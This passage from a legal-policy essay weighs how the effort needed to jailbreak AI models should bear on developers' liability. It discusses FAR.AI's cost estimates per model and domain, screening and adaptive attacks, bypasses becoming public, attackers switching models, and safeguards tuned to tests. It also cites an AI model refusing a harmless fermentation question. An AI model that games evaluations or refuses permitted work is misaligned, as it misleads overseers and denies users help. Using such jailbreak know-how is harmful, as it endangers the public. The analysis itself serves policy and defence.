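FAR.AI's dollar estimates assume an attacker who tries each combination of techniques on eight requests before deciding whether to test it thoroughly. Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost for an attacker who skips this screening and tests every combination 103 times. The table compares the two in the domains where they found universal jailbreaks.

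| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | \$102 | \$719 | \$307 | \$3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | \$136 | \$838 | \$393 | \$2,800 |
| Explosives | \$164 | \$925 | \$316 | \$1,900 |
| Cyber | \$206 | \$954 | \$581 | \$6,200 |

Safeguards count as weak if the cost is below \$500, moderate up to \$5,000 and strong above that. Without screening, all eight figures move up a band. Gemini's cyber safeguards go from moderate to strong, although the model hasn't changed.

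The lower figures are more realistic than the higher ones a developer's lawyer would quote, because no sensible attacker would give a combination another 95 tries after it had failed on the first eight requests. Even the lower figures may be too high. With three screening requests instead of eight, the median cost across the domains falls from \$393 to \$285 for Gemini and from \$164 to \$122 for Grok.

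If testers raise the success rate that a jailbreak needs to count as universal, the model looks easier to break. The estimated cost falls because the attacker needs fewer requests to confirm that a jailbreak meets the stricter definition. Raising the required rate from 75 to 90 per cent reduces the number of requests in the formula from 103 to about 25.

The \$14,200 bound for the models that never failed is also hard to interpret as a price. It is the same with and without screening, although under the formula an attacker who screens, dropping hopeless combinations after eight attempts, should spend far less. The bound is 69 to 139 times Grok's figures with screening, but only 15 to 20 times without screening.

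The ranking is much more stable than the prices. At every setting, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the strongest, Gemini was in between, and Grok was the cheapest to break. A court could therefore rely on the finding that Grok's safeguards were weaker than Gemini's, but not on the finding that they cost \$206 to break.

The attacker's skill matters even more than the method. On Grok, FAR.AI's experienced tester found one universal jailbreak for every 1.3 combinations, compared with one for every 16 in the random search. On Gemini, the rates were one in 2.2 and one in 56. Gemini is therefore about 3.5 times as hard to break as Grok by random search, but less than twice as hard by the expert's results.

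The expert concentrated on a few techniques that usually help, while the random search wasted many attempts on techniques that made no difference or reduced the chance of success. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave says that many of the most effective techniques resemble social engineering of "a rather credulous individual". Someone with no technical training might therefore learn to choose effective techniques.

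The dollar figures leave out the cost of expertise. According to the podcast's notes, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Several weeks of a specialist's pay could easily exceed \$14,200. Timm and colleagues accept that, for attackers without their toolkit, the estimates are useful for comparing models but don't give an absolute price.

### After somebody publishes a bypass

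In the invented negligence example, only 1 per cent of 1,000 would-be misusers could use the hard bypass, so the expected loss was \$50,000 a year. If somebody posts it online, everyone who could manage the easy bypass can use this one too:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.60 \times 0.01 \times \$500{,}000 = \$3{,}000{,}000$$

The developer didn't owe the \$200,000 filter before publication, but it clearly does now.

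It could reply that it should be judged by the risk it faced before anyone published the bypass. But publication is itself a foreseeable risk. Suppose there is a probability *q* that somebody publishes the bypass at the start of the year and that it then remains open all year. The expected loss is

$$(1-q) \times \$50{,}000 + q \times \$3{,}000{,}000$$

This exceeds \$200,000 once *q* is above about 5 per cent, so even a small chance of publication can oblige a developer to install the filter in advance, however hard the bypass was to find.

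The developer has a better answer if it can cheaply block a bypass within a week of publication. Even if publication is certain, the wider group of misusers then has only seven days to use the bypass, which adds about \$57,000 to the year's expected loss, for a total of roughly \$107,000. The \$200,000 filter is then no longer worth its cost. A developer could reasonably rely on a high discovery cost together with fast repairs, but often not on the discovery cost alone.

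Developers of open-weight models don't have this option. Struppek and colleagues warn that people can reuse a published template against such a model indefinitely.

Developers also have some influence over whether researchers publish jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which researchers report security flaws. This gives researchers less reason to keep a jailbreak private, and a company that refuses reports can hardly claim to be surprised when one is published. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay, but anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

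A severity scale that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 grades how easily people can obtain a jailbreak, as well as its capability, breadth and ease of use, which the Frontier Model Forum's system also covers. A jailbreak that requires specialist knowledge scores low on availability until it is widely available online, when it scores high. The score can therefore rise suddenly without any change to the model.

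How quickly a developer must then act is unsettled. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, writes that the Commerce Department issued its order on Fable 5 when Anthropic did not immediately fix the reported jailbreak and disable access, but that the jailbreak's severity remains contested. The order came three days after the model's release, which left very little time to confirm a report, train a new classifier and check how many honest users it would block.

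### Which date counts

Attacks tend to take less effort as tools improve. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes AI attackers trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. An automated search by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has already beaten the best-defended systems. Automation also helps defenders. Gleave says OpenAI trained one model to look for weaknesses and another to resist it, with each improving in response to the other.

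A court could measure the cost of elicitation at the model's release, at the time of the harm or at trial, and the choice could decide the case. Suppose the cost of finding a universal jailbreak halves every six months, a rate invented for illustration. A model that cost \$14,200 to break at release would cost about \$220 to break three years later, when a lawsuit might reach trial. It would have moved from FAR.AI's strong band to its weak one while its safeguards stayed the same. Blaming the developer for the later figure would be unfair, because it would judge the developer by advances made after release.

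The release date is better for judging the design, because the developer could use only the defences available by then. Adopting a defence also takes time. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, and Gleave thinks companies should start about a year before they need them. Anthropic deployed its Constitutional Classifiers with a model in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences that July. A competitor that launched a model in July 2026 therefore had about a year to build something similar, while one that launched in September 2025 could more plausibly say it hadn't had time.

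A court that considered only how well the safeguards held up at release would excuse a company that later learned of a serious weakness and ignored it. Anthropic says universal jailbreaks likely "will eventually be found", and that it said so when it released Fable 5. A company that expects its safeguards to fail at some point shouldn't rely on its launch tests for as long as it sells the model.

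If a company runs the model itself, a fairer measure would be the effort needed on the day of the harm, with the tools attackers had then, because the company could have strengthened the safeguards up to that day. If people have downloaded the model, it makes more sense to measure the effort needed on the release date, because the developer lost control of the model then. However, the developer should have allowed for the likelihood that attacks would get easier, since it knew it wouldn't be able to respond.

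An updated model needs its own test, because an update can strengthen some safeguards and weaken others. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### What the tests leave out

FAR.AI's tests left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the omission matters most for the models that did best.

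The testers also ran most of the models at high reasoning settings, which let a model reason for longer before it answers and usually make it harder to jailbreak. An attacker can choose the weakest setting, so the cost at a lower setting could be more relevant to a court.

A universal jailbreak may also be more than the attacker needs. Gleave suggests that people may focus too much on universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that unlocks a single key step could do great damage. The man who wanted to make a toxic gas needed one set of instructions, so it wouldn't have mattered to him if the same trick failed on most other chemistry questions. The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak could greatly overstate the effort he needed. It is a better guide to the effort required for a long project, in which the attacker needs many different answers.

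Account bans make an attack cost more than FAR.AI's formula measures, because the formula leaves out the expense of replacing banned accounts. Gleave considers bans weak currently because resellers make it easy to get another account. He says that Anthropic has blocked customers in China but that everyone he knows there has a Claude account.

He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps \$500 before a customer can use the latest model. A customer banned before spending the full deposit would lose the rest. If an attacker lost three accounts during a search that would otherwise cost \$206, the deposits could raise the total to about \$1,700. The company wouldn't have to check anyone's identity, but the deposit would shut out honest users who can't spare \$500.

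Bans and deposits deter an attacker only if the company notices him. An expert witness should therefore find out whether the company monitored the testers' accounts in the usual way. The measured cost would be too low for an ordinary attacker if the company had agreed not to ban the testers, but it would need little correction if the company had no effective monitoring anyway.

### Safeguards tuned to the test

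Once a test becomes important, developers have an incentive to do well on it without making their models much safer. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, warns that widely publicised kinds of jailbreak dominate evaluations while less visible kinds get too little attention. Developers may then overfit, defending against the familiar attacks but leaving their models vulnerable to others.

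Suppose Grok's developer blocked only the exact wording of the 63 combinations that worked in FAR.AI's random search. Repeating the test with the same 1,000 combinations would then turn up no universal jailbreaks, and the estimated cost would rise to more than \$14,200. But a new random sample of 1,000 would still contain about 63 that worked.

FAR.AI's toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so testers could easily detect such narrow tuning by drawing a new sample for each test and keeping it secret until the test was over. Timm and colleagues responsibly gave developers an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses, but this makes the original sample less useful for a retest.

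Some tuning is desirable. If a developer trained its model on millions of varied combinations of techniques and the model then resisted new combinations, it would really be harder to break with those techniques. The standard's designers hope companies will use the toolkit this way. They also plan to revise the standard as techniques change, so a developer that prepared only for the first version would probably do badly on the next. In a lawsuit, the two sides would need to specify which version they meant, since the same model could pass one and fail another.

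A developer can also raise its measured cost by refusing more requests of every kind, because the dollar formula doesn't count refusals of harmless requests. Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated the question as a biology risk and passed him to a less capable model. He thinks such broad restrictions are feasible for biology because few customers pay for help with it. They are much harder to maintain in cybersecurity, where malicious code can look a lot like the ordinary software that customers pay to have these models write.

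Companies may also concentrate on the subjects that outsiders examine most. Gemini and Grok resisted attacks on biology but not on chemistry, partly, according to Gleave, because early voluntary commitments focused on biology. It is also easier to separate safe questions from dangerous ones in biology. International treaties already name the chemical agents used as weapons, so the sensitive information is how to make them, which overlaps with legitimate industrial chemistry. A developer could therefore improve a single "weapons" score most easily by strengthening the subject it already defends best.

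### Attackers who switch models

A person whom one chatbot refuses can try another. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest advanced models that attackers can reach. If *k* models can all provide the same dangerous instructions and breaking them costs $C_1, \dots, C_k$, an attacker who knows these costs will pay only

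$$\min(C_1, \dots, C_k)$$

In FAR.AI's screened estimates for chemical weapons, breaking Grok costs \$102 and breaking Fable 5 costs more than \$14,200. If Anthropic doubled the cost of breaking Fable 5, an attacker who could get equally good help from Grok would still pay only \$102.

This creates the same problem for the Hand formula as a second easy bypass in the same model does. If 95 per cent of the misusers in the invented example would move to a rival's model and do the same damage, the \$200,000 fix would prevent only \$150,000 of the \$3 million in losses and would no longer seem worth its cost. Every developer with weak safeguards could then use the other developers' weak safeguards as an excuse.

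A court has good reasons to resist that argument. Accepting it would reward companies for being careless together, much as accepting industry custom would have in the tug case, where Hand rejected it. The argument also assumes that attackers can easily switch models. FAR.AI's post describes their search as a race, in which they might give up or be noticed by security staff before they find a model that will help. Each extra refusal therefore has some value, even if many attackers eventually succeed.

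The argument is stronger when the substitute is real and just as useful. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to demonstrate an attack for only one software flaw. Anthropic tested eight models on that flaw, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. Anyone who only wanted that demonstration gained almost nothing from bypassing Fable 5. Anthropic's proposed severity scale reflects this by giving a jailbreak a low capability score if widely available tools can do the same thing. However, Anthropic ran this comparison to defend its own product, and it covered only the flaws in one report.

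Open-weight models are the most important substitutes. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think these models are helping China close the capability gap with the United States. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one. He expects that if all American developers adopted the best existing safeguards, much of the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

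Expensive safeguards are easiest to justify for capabilities that no weaker or less protected model offers. A developer whose model is the only one able to help with a particular weapon can't say that the attacker would have used another one. If several open-weight models can give the same help a year later, strengthening the same safeguard may prevent much less harm.

### Whether jailbroken answers are useful

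If a jailbreak makes a model's answers worse, the effort needed to get an answer understates the effort needed to get a useful one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Checking bomb instructions for accuracy is difficult and dangerous, so they trained models to refuse questions with known answers on harmless subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then used eight jailbreaks to get the models to answer anyway.

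All the jailbreaks got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92 per cent. At the largest loss, an attacker would need about 12 times as many answers to get the same number of correct ones, and a novice might be unable to tell which ones were correct. The loss ranged from close to zero for many-shot prompts to above 90 per cent for some kinds of automated rewriting. A high success rate for automated rewriting may therefore exaggerate how much useful help an attacker gets.

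Jailbreaks reduce the performance of stronger models much less than that of weaker ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of biology and other science questions. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its normal performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 per cent when it could reason for as long as possible.

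Most of the jailbreaks disguised the question in some kind of code, which weaker models often failed to decipher. Stronger models could read the code and had enough capacity left to answer. The most effective attack, which relied on automated search, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2 per cent.

These results weaken any defence that relies on jailbroken answers being poor. They also give an attacker less reason to switch to a weaker model, because the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Struppek and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding after their attacks.

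Jailbreaks still reduce performance on some tasks. Across the five Claude models, the loss averaged 21.8 per cent on the questions that required the most reasoning and 12 per cent on those that mainly required recall. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 on a longer task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40 per cent.

Errors can accumulate over a long task. Suppose a jailbroken model keeps 92.3 per cent of its usual chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent. Over ten steps, it keeps

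$$0.923^{10} \approx 0.45$$

or 45 per cent of its usual chance of getting all of them right. A small loss on single questions could therefore still be a serious obstacle to someone following a long procedure, unless the attacker can recognise mistakes and ask again.

Zhu and colleagues work for Anthropic and tested only its models. Most of the jailbreaks they used can't get past the company's current classifiers, and they assume that results on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful ones. But their conclusion goes against the company's interest, since a large loss of quality would make its safeguards look better. They recommend that developers not rely on such a loss when arguing that a model is safe, unless they have tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task. A court could reasonably ask for the same testing from a developer that claims its jailbroken chatbot's instructions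 were useless.

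## Should attacker effort set the degree of fault, a minimum standard, or neither?

Courts and regulators could treat attacker effort as a measure of how much a developer is to blame, or require every safeguard to withstand a minimum amount of effort, set in dollars or hours. They could require safeguards to resist attacks as well as the best current defences do, or weigh effort alongside other evidence, such as what the developer knew. Or they could make developers pay for the harm regardless of attacker effort. The table shows roughly how the four test cases would be decided under each approach.

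| Approach | Long innocent conversation | One-line role-play | Copied template | Five-week expert attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding scale | Most at fault | Badly at fault | Badly at fault | Least at fault |
| Fixed minimum | Hard to apply, since nobody was attacking | At fault | Depends on whether finding or reusing the template counts | Not at fault |
| Current practice | Outside FAR.AI's standard | At fault if the trick works reliably | At fault if the template works reliably | Not at fault |
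| One piece of evidence | Depends on whether the developer should have tested long conversations | Probably at fault | At fault if it had time to find and block the template | Probably not at fault, unless it already knew of the attack |
| Effort irrelevant | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |

### Fault on a sliding scale

The sliding scale matches the intuition that a company whose chatbot can be bypassed with one line of role-play is more to blame than one whose chatbot takes five weeks to bypass. It also gives every developer a reason to keep improving its safeguards. Under a fixed minimum, a company that has just met the standard gains nothing in court by making its safeguards twice as hard to bypass, but on a sliding scale each improvement would reduce its blame. The evidence also suits a scale fairly well, because researchers can rank models by the effort needed to bypass them more reliably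 than they can measure the absolute effort a bypass takes.

In negligence law, however, a court decides only whether the developer took reasonable care. If the developer didn't, it is liable for the injury whether it fell slightly short or hardly tried. The ten people in hospital need the same treatment however long the poisoner spent bypassing the safeguards.

Other areas of law distinguish degrees of fault, treating recklessness, for example, as more serious than negligence. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, people are reckless if they know of a risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to others in their position, and fail to take a precaution whose burden is so small compared with the danger that the failure shows indifference. American juries can also add punitive damages to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. In California, the victim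 must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. An easy bypass could help prove that a risk was obvious, but it wouldn't show that anyone at the company knew about it and didn't care.

Juries sometimes divide fault by percentage, as one did in the post-hole digger case, and regulators can vary fines. Authorities setting a fine under the EU's AI Act must consider whether the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and how responsible it was given the technical measures it had taken. A company whose safeguards took weeks to bypass would have a good argument for a smaller fine.

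Even where the law recognises degrees of fault, attacker effort is a poor measure of them. In the invented example used to explain the Hand formula, the easy bypass caused expected losses of \$3 million a year. If a \$200,000 fix would have closed it, the expected losses were 15 times the cost of the fix. For the hard bypass and its \$20,000 filter, the ratio was only 2.5, so the developer with the easy bypass was more careless, as the sliding scale predicts. But if the only fix for the easy bypass cost \$5 million in blocked legitimate use, the ratio was 0.6. By the formula, that developer was not careless, although its safeguards were just as easy to bypass.

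The definition of recklessness depends on this ratio and on what the developer knew. Attacker effort affects the ratio because more people can use an easy bypass. But a judge who graded blame by effort alone would punish some developers for problems that nobody could have fixed without an excessive burden.

Long innocent conversations are another problem for the sliding scale. The user made no effort to bypass the safeguards, so the developer would get the most blame, more than one whose chatbot was bypassed through role-play. Yet a failure that happens in one conversation in a million may be much harder to find in testing than a role-play trick that works every time.

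### A fixed minimum in dollars or hours

The main attraction of a fixed minimum is certainty. A developer would know before release what its safeguards had to achieve, and a court could ask an expert to run a test instead of hearing long arguments about what was reasonable. Regulators already set a minimum time, in law, that safes holding controlled drugs must resist a break-in.

Someone would have to choose the minimum level of attacker effort. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that outside bodies eventually decide which developers must make a case that their models are safe, and whether each case is good enough. Standards organisations or auditors could start with voluntary reviews. But Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which protections it will then need. So although Anthropic favours outside review,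 it asks for safety arguments rather than a numerical minimum.

Anthropic recommends a higher bar for graver dangers and describes that bar in terms of the attacker. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, its safeguards should be hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". If a model could replace the world's leading specialists in designing new weapons, even a well-resourced team should be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes.

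Anthropic promises that filters for its own models will be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Outsiders could roughly check this minimum because Anthropic has published test results for early versions. The promise doesn't bind other developers, and Anthropic says it can't guarantee it will always meet its broader recommendations.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, but it leaves open how much is sufficient. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A gas attack that puts ten people in hospital is far less severe than that, so following the framework would prove little about the company's care in an ordinary injury case. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting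 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

A higher minimum makes sense for graver harms because more is at stake and because people who plan larger crimes are usually prepared to spend longer on them. Ten hours of work would put off many people who want to make a toxic gas this afternoon, but it would hardly delay somebody who expects to spend months on a biological weapon. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the U.S. government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), takes a similar view. It suggests that developers leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate with their safeguards in place and the risk they anticipate in the real world, with a larger margin for risks that are more severe or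 less certain.

A regulator could base the minimum on the budget of the attacker it wants to stop. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than \$30,000. This attacker couldn't afford to find a universal jailbreak if the minimum were \$30,000. But FAR.AI's test could not have shown that any model met this minimum, because its bound for the most robust models was \$14,200. To raise the bound to \$30,000, the testers would have had to try about 2,100 combinations without success, instead of 1,000. Even then, the result would apply only to a random search with their toolkit.

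The number would also go out of date as attacks became cheaper. A regulator could publish a new figure every year, or specify the attacker's tools and skills instead of a price, as the standards for safes do. Either way, a developer would need to know whether it must meet only the version in force at release or every later one too.

A more serious objection to a fixed minimum is that jailbreaks can be copied. Suppose the minimum is \$30,000, and somebody posts a jailbreak online that cost \$50,000 to find. The model has met the minimum, yet anyone can now get dangerous instructions in 15 minutes. Setting a separate minimum for reuse wouldn't solve the problem, because pasting almost any jailbreak takes little effort and nearly every model would fail. A fixed minimum can define how strong safeguards should be at release, but another rule is needed for what the developer must do once a bypass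 becomes public.

### A minimum set by current practice

Under Version 1.0 of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, developers should use "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the types it lists can reliably elicit practical help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues do not set a numerical threshold. They argue that precisely defining a strong level of security is complicated, but that it is much simpler to say a developer should adopt defences its competitors already use against attacks anyone can find.

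The standard covers only static attacks, which the attacker prepares in advance. It allows a second model to rewrite the request once, but it excludes the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI's tests also left out. Timm and colleagues note that running an adaptive attack for a handful of requests is affordable. An attacker who wants a single recipe may therefore be able to afford an attack that the testers couldn't include, so a model could pass the standard and still be vulnerable to that attack.

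That is one reason why passing the test proves little. Failing it, according to Timm and colleagues, "guarantees a lack of state-of-the-art security", because the developer has left open a weakness that publicly described methods could close. This inference is sound if the test was accurate, but it doesn't quite establish negligence. The law requires reasonable care, which may be less than the best available, so a victim would still have to show that the developer could have adopted the better defences at a tolerable cost.

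Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's hidden reasoning and internal activity, filtering requests and answers separately, training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of jailbreaks as well as single ones. They argue that if an automated search can find a weakness with little effort, the developer can easily fix it. The developer could certainly have run the same search, but it is less clear that the fix would be easy, because the standard sets no limit on how many harmless requests a model may refuse. A developer could meet it with a chatbot that refuses most of chemists' legitimate questions.

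#### Evidence of custom

A court could probably use the standard as evidence, but it is weak evidence of industry custom because only two of the four companies whose models FAR.AI tested, Anthropic and OpenAI, had no failures. The other two had many. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted every jailbreak, so the two companies' success was not limited to one release.

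The standard is better evidence that a precaution was feasible. Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios when the *T.J. Hooper* lost its barges, and the court still held the tugs liable. A standard may also matter in court even if no government has formally adopted it. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary frameworks such as NIST's can already carry weight in American negligence cases, because courts look to standards when they decide what reasonable practice requires. FAR.AI's standard is newer and comes from a single non-profit, so a judge would have more reason to let the developer challenge it.

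Its weight would also depend on how closely the test matched the circumstances of the injury. Some of the techniques in FAR.AI's toolkit change the system message or insert faked earlier messages, which people using an ordinary chatbot app can't do. A failure that depended on one of these would be weak evidence in the case of the man who typed a line of role-play into an app. The date matters too, because FAR.AI published the standard in July 2026 and nobody could have designed an earlier model to meet it, although many of the techniques were already public.

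#### When the industry gets worse

The main objection to making industry practice the minimum is that it can deteriorate. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk does not increase. Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, but it now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It explains that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

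That may be a sensible policy for a company, but it is a poor basis for a legal minimum. If both leading companies relaxed their safeguards in response to a careless competitor, a standard tied to their practices would fall too. A regulator could prevent this by requiring each version of the standard to be at least as strict as the last. Courts already have some protection against this, because they can find that a whole industry's safeguards are inadequate.

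If the richest companies keep improving, a standard tied to their practice could also become unaffordable for small developers whose models pose much less danger. The Minimal Standard partly avoids this problem by covering only a few grave kinds of misuse.

### Effort as one piece of evidence

Under the fourth approach, a court would consider how hard the bypass was, what the developer had tested, what it knew and how quickly it responded. The last three factors matter most when effort alone would mislead. Suppose specialists take five weeks to jailbreak each of two companies' chatbots, then publish both jailbreaks. One company blocks its jailbreak in two days, and the other takes two months. Both jailbreaks took the same effort to find, but only the second company was careless.

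Once a developer knows of a bypass and has a reasonable way to close it, leaving it open is a fault, however hard the bypass was to find. As a model, Kierans and colleagues point to cybersecurity, where liability depends on continued monitoring, coordinated disclosure of weaknesses and a duty to patch them.

If a rule counts only what a developer actually knew, the developer would be legally safer not looking for weaknesses. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A court should therefore also count what the developer would have learned from ordinary testing and from listening to outsiders.

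The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers set up channels for reporting misuse, pay rewards for finding flaws, and publish a policy on how researchers should disclose them. It also suggests that they promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow that policy in good faith. These guidelines are voluntary, but a company that had done none of this would have little basis for arguing that nobody had told it about a jailbreak.

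#### What official guidance asks for

According to both the American and the British guidance, developers should consider the attacker before they test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes five steps. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute recommends that outsiders collect some of the evidence or check what the developer has collected.

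The first step would be especially useful in court. If a company had written down that its safeguards should stop people with no technical training, a judge could compare that statement with the training of the person who got past them.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to compare their testers' skill, time and resources with a real attacker's, and to make the task easier if the testers have less. It also advises them to consider whether instructions for a bypass might become public, and whether they would hear about them early enough to respond. A company that followed this advice would test how easily others could reuse a bypass, as well as how hard it is to discover.

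#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could build one from attacker effort. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests and record how many answers they have obtained after each hour of work. Constant bans would waste the testers' time, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them. It then adds the time needed to get a new account, as measured by a separate team, to their total hours. This puts account bans and jailbreaks on the same scale, which FAR.AI's dollar formula does not do.

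The developer then estimates how much harm the extra hours prevent. In simplified notation, the expected yearly damage is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where *a* is the number of people who attempt the crime each year and *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt. The function *f(t)* describes how long these people are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. Safeguards delay success. If an attacker needs an extra time *E* to get round them, then

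$$p_{\text{protected}}(t+E) = p_{\text{unprotected}}(t)$$

Suppose 20 novices a year start a project that takes ten weeks with an unprotected model, and everyone who puts in the necessary time succeeds. Half of them are willing to spend at least ten weeks, so ten succeed. If 40 per cent would spend at least 12 weeks and 10 per cent would spend at least 20, safeguards that add two weeks reduce the number of successes to eight, and safeguards that add ten weeks reduce it to two. Safeguards that add ten hours make almost no difference. If one person would have succeeded without any AI, the model adds seven successes with the two-week delay and one with the ten-week delay.

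Comparing the effort a bypass takes with what the attacker is prepared to spend is a better use of attacker effort than setting a fixed minimum. A court can also check the developer's prediction against what happened. If the developer predicted that a novice would need 40 hours and one succeeded in 15 minutes, the court can ask whether the testing was poor or somebody had published a jailbreak.

Clymer and colleagues call their method a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Nobody knows how many people attempt such crimes or how soon they give up, and a company could choose assumptions that favor it. The method also works badly when a few answers are enough to cause great harm. The man who made the toxic gas needed only one answer, so a safety case designed for long weapons projects would have had little bearing on his case.

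#### How quickly a developer should respond

Safeguards can weaken after release, so Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer keep testing them for as long as it offers the model. Its testers search social media and buy jailbreaks on the black market, and the developer adds newly found jailbreaks to its training data every 24 hours. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the acceptable level, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

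They acknowledge that the month is arbitrary. In their simulation, the risk took three months to pass the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices needed time to make progress with their projects, so a month was fast enough. They add that a month would be too slow if the jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days.

Courts could reasonably judge how quickly a developer responded to a jailbreak by how soon an attacker could use it to do damage. A month might be acceptable for a jailbreak that helps only with a long and difficult project, but it is much too long for one that gives anyone the recipe for a toxic gas in 15 minutes. If a permanent fix would take too long, the developer can temporarily block the whole subject, although honest users will lose some help.

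Companies already collect some of the evidence a court would need. One of Anthropic's risk reports has a section on whether highly effective universal jailbreaks are publicly available and how the company has dealt with them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has a section on incident response and disclosure.

#### The cost of flexibility

Developers can reasonably object that this approach gives them little certainty. One jury might focus on the five weeks a safeguard withstood attack, while another might focus on a single email the developer left unread. Hindsight adds to the uncertainty, since almost any attack looks obvious after someone has used it to hurt people.

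Written records reduce the problem but don't remove it. A dated list of the attackers a company had in mind, the tests it ran and the fixes it rejected lets a court see the decision as it looked at the time. Failing to meet FAR.AI's standard could also create a presumption of fault, which the developer could rebut by showing that the available defences would have harmed too many honest users. That would give developers some of the certainty of a minimum standard without letting them treat meeting it as proof of care.

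### Liability whatever the effort

Some people think that inquiring into effort is a mistake. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues for strict liability, as for blasting with dynamite. He thinks the companies running advanced AI should pay for the harm it causes, because no precaution can fully remove its risks. Judges and juries would then not have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required. A victim might be able to recover the full amount from either the company that hosted the model or the person who used it.

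The evidence on jailbreaks gives this view some support, because testers have eventually broken even the best-defended systems. Some danger therefore remains however careful the developer is. In the invented example with the \$5 million fix, negligence law would leave the victims with \$3 million in losses a year, because the fix wasn't worth its cost. Under strict liability, the developer still wouldn't make the fix, but it would have to pay the victims. Attacker effort would affect how much the developer pays, since an easier bypass leads to more claims, but the court could ignore it.

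Porcaro acknowledges a weakness in the legal argument: courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by the risk of physical injury or property damage, and he was writing after a series of data breaches by OpenAI's models. The poisoned victims would meet this requirement more easily. However, the doctrine covers dangers that remain after everyone has taken reasonable care, and reasonable care might have removed a weakness to one-line role-play.

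Strict liability also makes a company pay for a poisoner's crime even if the company took every reasonable precaution. That could discourage companies from offering useful models at all, especially if one disaster could bankrupt them. Congress dealt with a similar worry about nuclear power in 1957 by capping the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage. If losses exceeded the cap, someone other than the operator would bear the rest.

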